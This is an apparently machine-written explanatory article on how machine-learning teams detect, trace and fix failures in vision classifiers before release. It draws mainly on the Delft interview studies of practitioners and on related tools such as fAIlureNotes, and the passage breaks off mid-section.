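# How machine-learning teams find, diagnose and fix failures in vision models before release, and what explanations contribute

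## What is a failure in a vision model, and how do we know what teams do about it?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Its most familiar product is the image classifier, which assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Most image classifiers are now deep-learning models. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers fitted to example images during training, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Before a model is released, somebody has to find out where it goes wrong and why, decide what to change, and judge when it is good enough. Practitioners often call this work debugging, as in ordinary software, and the comparison is useful up to a point.

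Errors that teams don't fix before release reach people. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), an interview study from Delft University of Technology, mentions mole classifiers that performed well in development but later proved inaccurate on dark skin because of biases in the data. *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (Balayn, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from the same university, describes a Google image-labelling service that mistook a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand for a gun. Mistakes like these can occur without a crash or an error message.

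### How a classifier is trained, tested and released

Suppose a team wants a classifier for rooms. It collects several thousand photographs and attaches to each one the label that the model should return. It sets part of the collection aside as a test set and trains on the rest. It also chooses an architecture, the arrangement of layers through which the pixel values pass; ResNet, a family of networks that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, is a common choice. The last layer produces one score z for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

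p(kitchen) = exp(z_kitchen) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model's layers, to raise the probability the model gives to the correct label. The usual measure of how badly the model does on one image is the loss, −ln(p), where p is that probability. If the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a kitchen, the loss is 0.36; if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. For each small batch of images, the training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually goes through the whole collection many times. The loss does not measure why the model gave a particular probability. If one model responds to ovens and another to the glossy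 lighting of estate agents' photographs, they have the same loss as long as they give the same probabilities.

Teams usually start with a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection, such as the more than one million photographs of ImageNet, rather than with random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. They also tend to augment those images with flipped, cropped or brightened copies to add variety.

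Then the team runs the finished model on the test set and counts the right answers. If the count is high enough for whoever approves the release, engineers build the model into an app or a camera, where it receives unlabelled images. Without labels, nobody knows how often the model is wrong unless somebody checks by hand or a user complains.

### Why its failures are hard to trace

When ordinary software gives a wrong result, an engineer can usually trace the calculation back, checking values along the way, to the line of code that departs from the specification. Changing that line leaves most of the program alone. This kind of debugging is much harder with an image classifier, whose code can run without error and still produce a wrong answer. The classifier computes its answer from the pixels using millions of weights, and an engineer cannot easily tell which of them represent ovens or sofas.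 Balayn and colleagues contrast this with models for tabular data, where each input column already has a meaning, such as age or income, whereas a raw pixel means nothing by itself. Teams also cannot test a vision model on every possible input, because the possibilities are unlimited.

The requirement is also vague. Nobody can define a kitchen precisely enough for a program to recognize one, which is much of the reason for training a model. No classifier is right every time, so one wrong answer does not settle whether the model falls short. Somebody has to choose a metric, a threshold and a set of images to measure on. The research literature describes many metrics, as Balayn and colleagues point out, but gives practitioners no guidance on which to use or what value should count as failing.

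Fixing a classifier is also difficult because teams normally retrain it, and retraining can change every weight. A change that helps the model recognize kitchens may make it worse at recognizing bedrooms.

### Failures and faults

A *failure* is behaviour of the model that differs from what somebody required of it, such as labelling a photograph of a kitchen "dining room". A *fault*, which many studies call a bug, is the cause of that behaviour in the data, the model or the training. The fault behind the mislabelled kitchen may be that tables appear in nearly every dining room in the training data and in hardly any kitchen. One fault can produce hundreds of failures. Most of the difficulty arises because a single failure usually has several plausible faults behind it.

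Balayn extends the chain at both ends. A developer's practice introduces a fault, the fault causes a failure, the failure creates a hazard (the risk that somebody comes to harm), and the hazard may lead to actual harm. The dissertation gives the example of a system that allocates welfare benefits. A developer cleans a dataset by deleting records with missing values, which removes most of one population from the training data. The model then makes more errors about members of that population, and they may lose benefits if nobody oversees the decisions. Only some cases at each step lead to the next, so a team cannot learn which faults matter just by counting them.

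A vision model can fail even when its label is correct. Balayn and colleagues borrow a distinction from the testing literature between output failures (of correctness, robustness or fairness) and process failures (of security, privacy or efficiency). They add a kind that this literature leaves out, which concerns a model's *features*, the visual patterns it uses to decide, such as an oven, a colour or a background. A *feature failure* occurs when a model relies on an irrelevant or incomplete feature. For example, a model that recognises living rooms by their televisions has a feature failure even though it will often be right. Feature failures commonly arise from a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not in the task itself.

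Balayn and colleagues expected to sort what practitioners told them into separate sets of failures, faults, evidence and steps, but found that the same item repeatedly appeared in more than one set. An irrelevant feature can be the failure that worries a practitioner, or a clue that helps trace a wrong label to a fault in the data. A correction can be the repair itself or a way to test a guess about the cause.

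According to Balayn's dissertation, research on ordinary debugging has mostly studied code that does not run properly, while technical research on machine learning has mostly studied poor design of the training pipeline. A third kind of fault occurs when a sound design is translated incorrectly into code, for instance when a script converts the images into the wrong format without anybody noticing. The 2023 Delft interviews concern design faults. Earlier literature split these into structural and training faults, but Balayn and colleagues distinguished five types after analysing what their participants described. The examples in this table are invented.

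| Fault type | What is wrong | Example in a room classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | The architecture, or the number and size of its layers | A network so large for 2,000 photographs that it memorises them and does badly on new ones (overfitting) |
| Data statistics | How many images each class has | 5,000 living rooms and 300 dining rooms |
| Data content | Which things appear in the images of which class | A television in every living room and in no other room |
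| Data engineering | How the team scales, filters, augments or labels the images | Images so small that a hob is a few grey pixels |
| Training parameters | The loss function, the batch size and similar settings | A learning rate (the size of each adjustment) so high that the weights never settle |

As far as Balayn and colleagues know, machine-learning research pays little attention to data-engineering faults. They suspect that the subject was left to a separate literature on data management, and they note that catching such faults early could save a team from having to retrain its model. The typology provides a vocabulary for discussing causes but doesn't show how often each type occurs. The type can also depend on how one describes the fault. For example, a shortage of dark kitchens in the data is a fault of content if one considers the lighting, but a fault of statistics if one counts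 dark kitchens as a separate group.

### Reading a confusion matrix

Teams usually start looking for failures with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the model predicted each class for each true class. Suppose a model is tested on 100 images of kitchens and 100 of dining rooms.

| | Model answers "kitchen" | Model answers "dining room" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True kitchens | 80 | 20 | 100 |
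| True dining rooms | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The right answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%. *Recall* for kitchens is the share of true kitchens that the model found, 80 / 100 = 80%. *Precision* for kitchens is the share of "kitchen" answers that were right, 80 / 90 = 88.9%. For dining rooms, recall is 90% and precision is 90 / 110 = 81.8%. The model therefore mistakes kitchens for dining rooms more often than the reverse, which accuracy alone would not show.

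The test set has only 100 kitchens, so the 95% confidence interval for the measured recall of 80% runs from about 71% to 87%. Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of rooms, so they can change even when the model does not. If users photograph 100 kitchens for every 20 dining rooms and the error rates stay the same, the model gets 80 + 18 = 98 of 120 right. Accuracy falls to 81.7%, and kitchen precision rises to 97.6%.

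An average over a class can also hide poor performance on part of it. Suppose 20 of the 100 kitchen images are dark, and the model recognises 8 of those and 72 of the 80 bright ones. Recall is 40% for dark kitchens and 90% for bright ones, but the matrix shows only the total of 80 out of 100. A *slice* is a group of images that share a property, such as darkness, and that a team evaluates together. Someone has to think of grouping the images by darkness before the team can measure recall on the dark ones.

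The matrix also doesn't show which features the model used. The model could have recognised all 80 correct kitchens by their ovens, or 30 of them by something accidental in the background, and the count would be the same. This is why the literature on software debugging, which Balayn and colleagues apply to vision models, distinguishes reactive from proactive search. *Reactive* search starts from an error already seen, such as one of the 20 kitchens in the dining-room column. *Proactive* search looks for failures that no metric has shown, which may mean examining the 80 right answers or asking what the test set lacks. Only proactive search has much chance of finding an *unknown unknown*, a wrong answer given with high confidence in a kind of case nobody thought to check.

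### The 2023 Delft interviews

Researchers have published many methods for finding and repairing failures, but when Balayn and colleagues looked for studies of how practitioners handle design faults in vision models, they found none. Balayn argues that not knowing how developers work is a primary reason why harms persist despite the available guidelines and methods. This claim is hard to check because, as the dissertation acknowledges, there are no precise estimates of the number of accidents.

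Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. The participants (13 men and 5 women) were data scientists, data engineers or software engineers with at least three years' experience in companies or public bodies such as hospitals. Their fields included X-ray diagnosis, airport luggage screening, banking and the detection of fraud in text, so not all of them worked mainly on vision. The researchers recruited them through their own network, professional social networks and introductions by earlier participants, and did not pay them. They grouped the participants by experience with computer vision: 4 had built a vision model only a few times, 7 had less than four years' experience of model development, and 7 had more.

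Each interview followed a prepared outline with room for follow-up questions. After asking about the participant's background, the interviewers presented a written scenario and asked the participant to describe what they would do, why, and how they would decide that the model was ready. Near the end, they went back over steps the participant had skipped. They also showed examples of *local* and *global* explanations. Local explanations cover a single answer. One example is a *saliency map*, a heat map that estimates which pixels influenced the answer. Global explanations cover the model's behaviour over many images. One of those shown linked the combination of a sofa and a television to the answer "living room".

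In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. An intern has built a model that classifies rooms as a bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen or living room. He collected images through Google's search engine, augmented them by flipping, cropping and changing the brightness, and fine-tuned a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The internship has ended, and the participant takes over the model and has to say whether the company can deploy it, and if not, what to improve and how. The participant starts with the test accuracy, the confusion matrix and a handful of example images, each with its true label and the model's prediction. Balayn and colleagues kept the wording vague on purpose, to see what people would do unprompted, and tested the scenario in two pilot interviews.

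Balayn and colleagues chose the examples to simulate faults they had planned in advance. The largest is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the images used to build the model and those it will be used on. Images from a web search tend to be professional, high-resolution photographs of fancy rooms, while the users would photograph plainer rooms with simple cameras. The session included no user photographs, so participants had to infer the shift from the description, though the interviewers stressed where the images came from and where the model would be used. The confusion matrix could not help them find it, because a model that depends on good lighting scores well on both the training and test images if both come from the same web search.

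The other planted faults were biases in the content of the images. One was specific to a class. Every living room in the training data had a television and no other room did, a pattern that would change in deployment. During training, relying on the television lowers the loss on living rooms as well as relying on any real sign of one, and the television is more dependable than most of those signs. The model would also score well on a test set with the same pattern, but it may label a user's photograph of a bedroom with a television as "living room". Another bias was less specific, with cats in every picture of certain classes. The examples also contained smaller hints. Among the kitchens, only the one that the model had labelled a dining room contained stools, and the living rooms that it labelled bedrooms all contained a sofa that looked like a bed.

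Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could notice what a participant did not bring up, which would be harder in a general conversation about work. They analysed the transcripts by thematic coding, in which a researcher labels each passage with short descriptions, called codes, and groups the codes into themes. The two interviewers coded the first 10 interviews separately, reconciled their differences, and recoded the whole set, ending with 197 codes in 14 themes.

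### How far the interviews can be trusted

The participants were all discussing one imaginary model, with no code to open and no deadline. Balayn and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a different case for each participant would have made comparison unfair and raised confidentiality problems, that working with code would have required longer sessions, and that no participant asked for the code. One participant called the scenario "a very realistic use case". It is unclear how the artificial setting biases the results. Participants may have described more care than they take on a working day, when they have deadlines. They might also catch things with their own data and colleagues at hand that they would miss in an hour with an unfamiliar model.

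The interviews also record what participants say they do, and someone who says they plan to try a second dataset has not yet tried one. Omissions are even harder to interpret. A participant who never mentions distribution shift may be unaware of it, think it too obvious to mention, or have run out of time. The follow-up questions help distinguish these cases, but they also suggest ideas to the participants. A practice that someone described before any prompting is therefore better evidence than one they mentioned only after seeing the slides with explanations.

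Eighteen participants is a normal number for research of this kind. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 industry practitioners about how they make models interpretable, and *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) draws on 17 interviews in organisations that earlier studies had neglected. Samples of this size are good for showing that a practice exists, but not for estimating how common it is. If one practitioner in ten follows some habit, 18 people picked at random will include at least one of them about 85% of the time (1 − 0.9^18). But if half the sample does something, the share among all practitioners could lie anywhere between about 29% and 71%. Both calculations assume random selection, which recruitment through contacts does not provide. *Outside Big Tech* also found that scarce resources create their own tensions in machine-learning work. The Delft team grouped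 its participants by experience with vision rather than by their employers' resources, so it could easily have missed differences between well-funded and poorly funded teams.

Comparisons by experience also need some caution. The published quotations are labelled with the speaker's experience level, but for at least seven of the 18 participants the label differs between quotations. Participant 10, for instance, is labelled as having low experience in one place and high experience in another. The group sizes of 4, 7 and 7 are consistent, and the researchers may well have worked from correct records, but readers cannot rebuild the comparison from the quotations. They have to take Balayn and colleagues' statements about whole groups on trust, and a single quotation is weak evidence about beginners or experts.

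Balayn and colleagues think these limits affect how widely their findings apply, but not whether the findings are valid. That seems right for findings that some practitioners do a particular thing, but too generous for claims about what practitioners in general fail to do. The study also covers only image models before release, and mainly failures of correctness and of features.

The model in the scenario is also typical of its time, with five fixed classes and fine-tuning images whose source the team knows. Many teams now start from much larger models trained on images and text together, and often they cannot inspect the training data. A spurious cue such as a television can mislead these models too, but an engineer who has never seen the training images will have a harder time finding out why the model relies on it.

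*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) appears to confirm the 2023 interviews, but it should not count as a second source because the two papers may report the same interviews. The 2022 paper presents a tool for inspecting vision models and reports 18 semi-structured interviews held to prepare for it. Like the 2023 interviews, these used a room-classification scenario, showed right and wrong predictions, and asked whether the model was ready for deployment. Neither paper states that the interviews are the same, and the 2022 paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 18 in one place for the preparatory interviews alone and in another for these and the design sessions together.

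## Which failures do teams look for, and which do they miss?

In the Delft interviews, Balayn and colleagues asked 18 practitioners whether a company could deploy an intern's room classifier. The practitioners decided for themselves what counted against it, and they paid most attention to its wrong answers. Participant 3 said, "The confusion matrix is where I start."

The participants disagreed about which errors to examine first. Most chose the frequent ones and looked for the class with the most errors. The matrix from the previous section shows why this is appealing. The model labels 20 kitchens as dining rooms and 10 dining rooms as kitchens, so halving the first kind of error removes as many mistakes as eliminating the second. Two experienced participants started with the rarest errors. They reasoned that these mark the cases that are hardest for the model, and that solving them might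 solve the frequent ones too. Another participant wanted to look at both the very good and the very bad results to find the features that mattered.

The interviews cannot show which order finds more failures, because nobody carried out either one. Both start from errors on the test set, so neither would reveal the shift from web images to users' photographs.

### Failures that only a few people raised

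Two of the 18 participants raised the difference between web images and users' photographs as a problem of *robustness*, a model's ability to keep working when its images change in natural ways. Participant 4 noticed that the sample images were all bright, whereas a phone picture on a cloudy day would be dark, and planned to test the model on a second dataset. Participant 9 guessed that the training images came from catalogues and did not expect the model to work in people's houses. Balayn and colleagues count both as experts, though participant 9 is among those whose experience label varies.

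Several other participants knew about distribution shift but were not worried, because they would try to get a representative training set anyway. That plan is sensible, but a team can only carry it out if it has some idea of how its current images differ from the users' images, and these participants had set that question aside.

Six participants raised unknown unknowns, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. That confidence makes them difficult to catch once the model is in use. For example, an app that asks for another photograph when the model gives its answer a probability of 0.4 would accept a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98. Participant 12 blamed such blind spots on systematic bias in the data and recommended crowdsourcing, or having many people online search for them, because automatic methods were not reliable.

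Participants raised unfairness only occasionally, and not always by that name. Participant 13 said that what counts as a kitchen or a dining room depends on the person and the culture, so the right answer may differ between homes. Participant 8, an expert, considered unfairness irrelevant to the scenario, but Balayn and colleagues doubt that because rooms look different in different parts of the world. Participants also gave little attention to privacy and adversarial attacks (deliberate changes to an image that make a model answer wrongly).

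Only two of the 18 participants raised robustness, which is weak evidence about the profession because the sample is so small. It is better evidence that robustness is easy to overlook, since the other 16 didn't raise it even though the interviewers had stressed where the images came from.

### Waiting for an error or going to look for one

In a reactive search, the obvious first step is to pick a cell of the confusion matrix, open its images, and compare them with images of the same class that the model got right. Participants who searched proactively had no known error to start from. Some studied saliency maps to judge whether the highlighted features made sense, some compared the training images with photographs they imagined users would take, and others looked for more varied pictures that might expose gaps in what the model had learned. Often they found hidden failures by accident, while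 examining the model's wrong answers.

Such chance discoveries reveal only some faults. Anyone who looked at the living rooms that the model labelled bedrooms would probably have noticed the bed-like sofas. But nothing about the errors pointed to the television, because the living rooms that the model labelled correctly had one too. To find that fault, a practitioner would have had to ask what the living rooms in the data had in common and whether users' living rooms would have it too.

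Participants with little vision experience did not know where to focus, so they spent much of their time trying to understand the model before turning to specific errors. The middle group concentrated on obvious errors. The experts discussed all the goals. But although the scenario called for proactive search, Balayn and colleagues report that 75% of the middle and high groups combined discussed it only when prompted. Those groups have 14 members, and 75% of 14 is 10.5, so the figure is either approximate or calculated from a different base.

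They could discuss the idea once somebody raised it, but they did not habitually start with it. An interview cannot show whether a colleague or a checklist prompts them to consider it at work.

The 75% is consistent with another count in the study, that 17 of the 18 participants discussed features, because people can discuss features during a reactive search. For example, someone might open a saliency map to find out why the model labelled a kitchen as a dining room.

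Later interviews describe a similar routine. For *VibE* (2025), Yuan, Walker and colleagues interviewed seven engineers at one technology company who had 4 to 11 years' experience in computer vision. The engineers typically began with an overview of the metrics, then looked at the images on which the model did worst. One interviewee in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), which is not limited to vision, had scripts that recorded the details of each failure in a table as it occurred. These studies are too small to establish a trend, but the practices they describe also start from errors that somebody has already seen.

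### When the answer is right and the feature is wrong

Some Delft participants counted relying on the wrong features as a failure in itself. They judged a model faulty if its saliency maps showed no relevant features, or if it recognised a kitchen without appearing to use the fridge or the oven. Others had not known, or had forgotten, that a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. They would look into features only after dealing with the wrong answers, which seemed more urgent.

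A few participants would never treat features as a separate problem. They would test the model on new images representative of its future use. If it made more errors on those images, it might be using the wrong features. Otherwise, they would accept its features, however irrelevant they looked to a person.

This last view has advantages, because a team can count wrong labels. A saliency map only estimates what the model used, and somebody still has to decide what it should have used. Participant 4, who did look at features, found that decision hard. A bath should stand out in a bathroom and a table in a dining room, but a kitchen can also have a table. Participant 13 stopped looking at saliency maps once a model's accuracy reached 99.9%.

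However, the view depends entirely on the test data. Balayn and colleagues point out that contractual or privacy reasons may prevent a team from collecting representative images. The room classifier, for example, needs photographs taken inside blind people's homes. Without them, the team has only the web images, in which the television never causes the model to make a mistake.

Even with representative data, a team can miss a model's reliance on the wrong feature if the cases that expose it are uncommon. Suppose the team does collect 500 user photographs, of which 10 show a bedroom with a television. The model labels all 10 "living room" and gets 90% of the other 490 right. Its accuracy is 441 / 500 = 88.2%, against 90% on the web images. With 500 photographs, the margin of error around 90% is about ±2.6 percentage points, so the team would see nothing unusual, even though a user who keeps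 a television in the bedroom could get the wrong answer every time.

Some requirements are about which features a model uses. One participant mentioned that models should not pick up on pacemakers. An X-ray classifier that relies on pacemakers to detect heart disease could be accurate on a hospital's existing patients, many of whom already have one, but of little use for finding new cases.

The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust a test set. If a team has plenty of images from real use, including the unusual combinations, and no requirement that rules out particular features, the case for tolerating odd features is strong. The Delft scenario did not include such images.

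### Missing labels and fairness testing

A team can measure performance on a slice only if it can pick out the images in it. The engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed found this difficult in practice. A dataset may record people's age and gender but not tattoos or head coverings, either of which could affect the result. One engineer described spending one to two hours picking out images with particular facial features by hand and keeping the list in a file. In their existing routine, the engineers had to think of each trait themselves, whereas the software that Yuan and colleagues built proposes such groups automatically.

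Fairness testing compares a model's results between groups of people, so it needs the same kind of information. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one South American software company, for 15 to 25 minutes each. The interviewees worked on four projects, including a face-recognition system and an application that translates sign language into Portuguese text.

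These teams did test for bias. One person described introducing people with different skin tones to see how the algorithm responded, and altering images by changing shirts, positions and the characteristics of people's hands. Another described trying to assemble a database that reflected Brazil's ethnic diversity. But de Souza Santos and colleagues found that most of this work was ad hoc and had no formal guidelines. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, and the company's professional testers played only a limited part.

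Research offers more exact conditions, such as *equal opportunity*, which requires a model to have the same recall for every group. One interviewee said that the team used accuracy, recall and precision to make sure there were no apparent biases. As with the dark kitchens, the team would find a gap between groups only if it calculated those metrics separately for each one.

Very few people in Delft raised failures caused by extreme changes in the data, such as large variations in lighting, when they considered an imaginary project. Here the projects were real, and Participant 17 said that the team had not thoroughly tested how the model would react to such changes. Three others described similar gaps.

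Some interviewees attributed the lack of depth to pressure for quick results. They also lacked data on under-represented groups, clear metrics, suitable tools, and colleagues with the experience to notice certain biases.

All this comes from a single company, and only two of the four projects clearly involve vision. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4 Omni, to extract the relevant passages from the transcripts, and checked a random 20% of the extracts by hand. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study that included computer vision practitioners, lists as a limitation that participants may overstate what they know or do about fairness in order to appear fair. If people at the South American company felt the same pressure, their admissions about lighting are more credible than their claims about testing.

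### Models that somebody else trained

Many products use a model that another organisation trained and published. The product team has to find out whether the model suits its users, and the person who checks may be a designer with little technical knowledge of AI.

For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten user researchers, designers and product managers about how they discover a model's limits. The interviewees had worked with AI products for an average of 5.2 years. Their methods for finding these limits proactively depended on what was available to them.

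| What the practitioner has | Ways of looking for failures before release |
|---|---|
| Neither the model nor user data | Speculation, past failures, imagined users, science fiction |
| User data only | User research, role play, "Wizard of Oz" tests in which a person pretends to be the model |
| The model only | Documentation, error reports, conversations with engineers, quality checks |
| Both | Trying the model on users' images, prototype demonstrations, tests with users |

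The reactive methods were trial launches, user feedback and error logs, all of which need a working model and real users. Several participants relied on these because they lacked the time, knowledge and tools to look for failures earlier. By the time a model has real users, changes are hard to make and failures may already have harmed people.

Moore and colleagues also asked the participants to find failures in DETR, a published *object detector*, which draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and names it. The imagined product was an app that teaches foreign words from photographs. Each participant tried between three and ten images, and some of the failures they found would not appear in a confusion matrix of the model's own classes. For example, DETR labelled a croissant "cat" because it had no class for croissants. One participant had heard that vision models have difficulty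 with people of colour, and found that DETR missed a dark-skinned person in a picture. He then tried a picture of a person with many facial tattoos, and DETR missed that person too.

Moore and colleagues built their tool, fAIlureNotes, around this kind of probing. The designer describes a type of user and a situation, uploads or generates a picture, and draws a labelled box around each object that the app should name. The program then runs the model and pairs the designer's boxes with the model's boxes so that the total cost is as low as possible:

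cost of a pair = 0.5 × label mismatch + 0.5 × box mismatch

The label mismatch is 0 if the two names agree and 1 if they differ. The box mismatch grows as the boxes differ more in position and size. The program counts a pair as a correct detection if the names match and a false one if they don't. It counts an unpaired designer's box as a missed object and an unpaired model's box as an unnecessary detection. It also flags any object whose name is not among the model's classes. The designer therefore decides what counts as a failure before seeing the model's answer.

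Ten other practitioners tried both fAIlureNotes and DETR's page on Hugging Face, a platform for published models. Visitors to the page can read the model's documentation and upload test images. The researchers varied which one participants used first. Participants spent about six minutes on each image with fAIlureNotes and five with the page. All ten produced notes on how the app should handle the failures they had found when they used fAIlureNotes, but none did with the page, although five described patterns aloud.

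The comparison favours the tool because it has a canvas for sorting failures, while the page has nowhere to keep them. Participants also received a detailed walkthrough of the tool. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the tool in a real workplace and that it does not directly address fairness, so it is unclear whether the notes covered the failures that real users would encounter.

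In the sessions, 66.7% of the objects that participants marked were not among the model's classes. Unnecessary detections were the most common error (56.4%), ahead of missed objects (24.5%) and false detections, or wrong labels (8.2%). These shares depend on the pictures that ten people happened to choose in an hour. Part of the pattern also comes from the task, since a room classifier always gives exactly one label and cannot miss an object. Still, most Delft participants began with wrong labels, the least common of the three errors, and a team that checked only those would have overlooked most of what bothered these designers.

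Teams can now also build on a *vision-language model*, which learns from images and text together and answers questions about a picture in ordinary language. It is not limited to a short list of classes, so a missing word for "croissant" is less of a problem. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, lists other failures, including describing objects that are not in the picture and performing unevenly where the training data under-represent a group or culture. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds brittle grounding, an unreliable link between the words and what the image shows. The wording of the question can also cause a failure, so *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares changes to the image, to the text and to both at once.

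Apps like the one imagined in the Delft scenario now run on such models. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) draws on interviews with 14 visually impaired users of one such app, Be My AI. The app had trouble identifying what users intended and could not give adequate feedback in real time. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with 20 blind and low-vision people, cites earlier tests of live prototypes built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The prototypes handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed in changing settings where users wanted spatial guidance. Newer models may do better, but a team that tested its model only on still photographs would have missed this failure, however many it used.

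There is much less evidence on how teams look for such failures. The nearest interview study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), concerns language products. Its 19 participants write prompts for existing models and integrate them into products. Only three are data scientists, while four are designers and two work in marketing. They must judge qualities that are specific to their product and often hard to define, much as Moore and colleagues' participants did with DETR. A vision team that builds on an existing model may likewise have no training images to inspect, but it can still photograph a bedroom with a television and check the model's output.

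## How do teams trace a failure to its cause?

Once a team notices that its model labels kitchens as dining rooms, it has to work out which of several plausible faults caused the mistake. Balayn and colleagues compared software engineers' routine for tracing faults with what their 18 participants described. The examples here are invented.

| Step | Ordinary software | Room classifier | What the Delft participants did |
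|---|---|---|---|
| Gather context and form a hypothesis | The total is wrong because the program applies a discount twice | The model misreads kitchens because they contain stools | Common for faults in the data, often missing for other faults |
| Prepare a test | Add a line that prints the total after each discount | Find or make pictures that differ only in the stools | Rare |
| Run the test | Run the program and read the totals | Run the model on both sets of pictures | Three participants |
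| Correct the hypothesis or the program | Delete the second discount | Change the data and retrain | Most went more or less straight here |

The participants worked by trial and error. Most didn't test their hypotheses about what caused a failure, and when they suspected something other than the data, many tried other models without first forming a hypothesis. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of efficient ways to test hypotheses about vision models.

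### The experts' order of elimination

Experts ruled out faults in a fixed order. They first checked the model's structure and the data statistics, such as the number of images per class, and then the data engineering or training parameters. They examined the content of the images only as a last resort.

In the early stages, the experts trained many versions of the model with different architectures, settings and image processing, and kept the best. Participant 14 described trying different architectures as something "that I do dumbly at the beginning". The experts used their experience to choose which settings to try first. Their only hypothesis, which they left unspoken, was that they had not yet found the best settings.

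Participants gave reasons for this order. Participant 8, whose experience label also varies between quotations, said, "Looking at the images is the last step." This participant could assume from prior knowledge, without opening any images, that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. Participant 14 saw the architecture as a limit on what the model could achieve. Once performance reached a reasonable level, Participant 14 no longer considered the architecture the main problem and would check the augmentation or try other datasets.

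This order could also save staff time, because a computer can train ten versions overnight, while someone has to spend a day looking through images. But Participant 16 considered changing the model more expensive than collecting data, because it requires a machine-learning expert, whereas a company can pay an online crowd to supply data.

The order works badly in the Delft scenario, because a model of any architecture can learn to rely on televisions. Comparing ten architectures on web images would not expose this reliance, and the highest-scoring model might be the one that relies on televisions most.

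Less experienced participants started with the faults they knew best, which were mostly in the data. Participant 6, who was unfamiliar with ways to improve the model itself, hoped that stronger data would let it learn "something deeper". Some in this group wrongly assumed that better data could fix every failure. A small network that suits 2,000 photographs may be too simple to make use of 50,000, and the team would then have to change the model too.

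Beginners therefore reached the images sooner than experts. However, the participants with the least experience never suggested that the model might be using an irrelevant feature, because they did not think features could be wrong or did not know how to identify them. Someone who looks at the living rooms early but doesn't consider this possibility may see the televisions without suspecting that they matter.

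### What each piece of evidence can reveal

*Training curves* plot the average loss after each pass through the data, with one curve for the training images and one for validation images, which the team keeps out of training. Participant 3 wanted to see both fall. If the training and validation losses are 0.60 and 0.70 after five passes but 0.05 and 1.10 after twenty, the model has overfitted. It now gives the right label for the training images with near certainty but does worse on new ones. If both curves stay near 1.6, the model has learned almost nothing, because a model that gives each of five rooms a probability of 0.2 has a loss of −ln(0.2) = 1.61. The learning rate may be wrong, or a script may have scrambled the labels.

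Both curves would also fall for a model that relies on televisions.

A cell of the confusion matrix shows which two classes the model confused and in which direction, and this can be enough to reject a hypothesis. If the training data had too few dining rooms, we would expect the model to answer "dining room" too seldom. In the matrix from the first section, it gives that answer 110 times for 100 dining rooms, so a shortage probably isn't the cause. Participants often used such evidence to check quickly that nothing contradicted their guess. This is weaker than a test, because a wrong guess can also fit everything already known.

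To find faults in the data, participants looked through the images for recurring elements, rare objects that might confuse the model, and signs of bad processing, such as low resolution or unrealistic augmentation. Besides the usual comparison of misclassified images with correctly classified ones, Participant 17 proposed comparing the misclassified kitchens with a random sample of all kitchens to see how varied the class was.

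These comparisons usually suggest several possible causes. The misread kitchen in the Delft examples had stools, but it must also have differed from the other two kitchens in lighting, layout and many other ways.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a similar difficulty with a food detector. An engineer looked at the burgers where the model's box overlapped least with the correct one. All of them had other food in the background, including bread and side dishes. The engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither had caused the errors.

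### Five kinds of hypothesis

The hypotheses that Delft participants formed about features and data content fall into five kinds.

| Hypothesis | What it supposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features | The model relies on something that does not define the class | A sink leads the model to answer "living room" (Participant 1) |
| Incomplete features | The model has not learned enough features to recognise some images | Kitchens need an oven and a stove, so the data should show these adequately (Participant 17) |
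| Over- or under-emphasised features | The model gives a feature too much or too little weight | The model looks for tables in a kitchen instead of a sink or stove (Participant 7) |
| Unknown unknowns | Wrong or missing features cause confident errors that nobody expects | Comparing what the model learned with what it should have learned would uncover them (Participant 7) |
| Presence or absence of elements | The picture lacks something typical of its class, or contains something misleading | A bedroom photograph with no bed gets the answer "kitchen" (Balayn and colleagues) |

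The kinds overlap, since one could call the stools an irrelevant feature, an over-emphasised one, or a misleading element in the picture. The choice affects what happens next, because the first two descriptions imply a fault in the model, while the last may only mean that the photograph is hard.

A hypothesis also depends on how specifically someone describes the images. Participant 14 noticed an unusual bed in a bedroom image that the model got wrong, and guessed that the dataset needed more beds that were "not classic". Another person might have blamed the bed's colour or the shape of its headboard, and collected different photographs.

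### Using the correction as the test

Most participants who had a hypothesis about the cause tested it by making the corresponding correction, retraining the model and looking for an improvement. This saves a step if the hypothesis is right, but the result can be hard to interpret.

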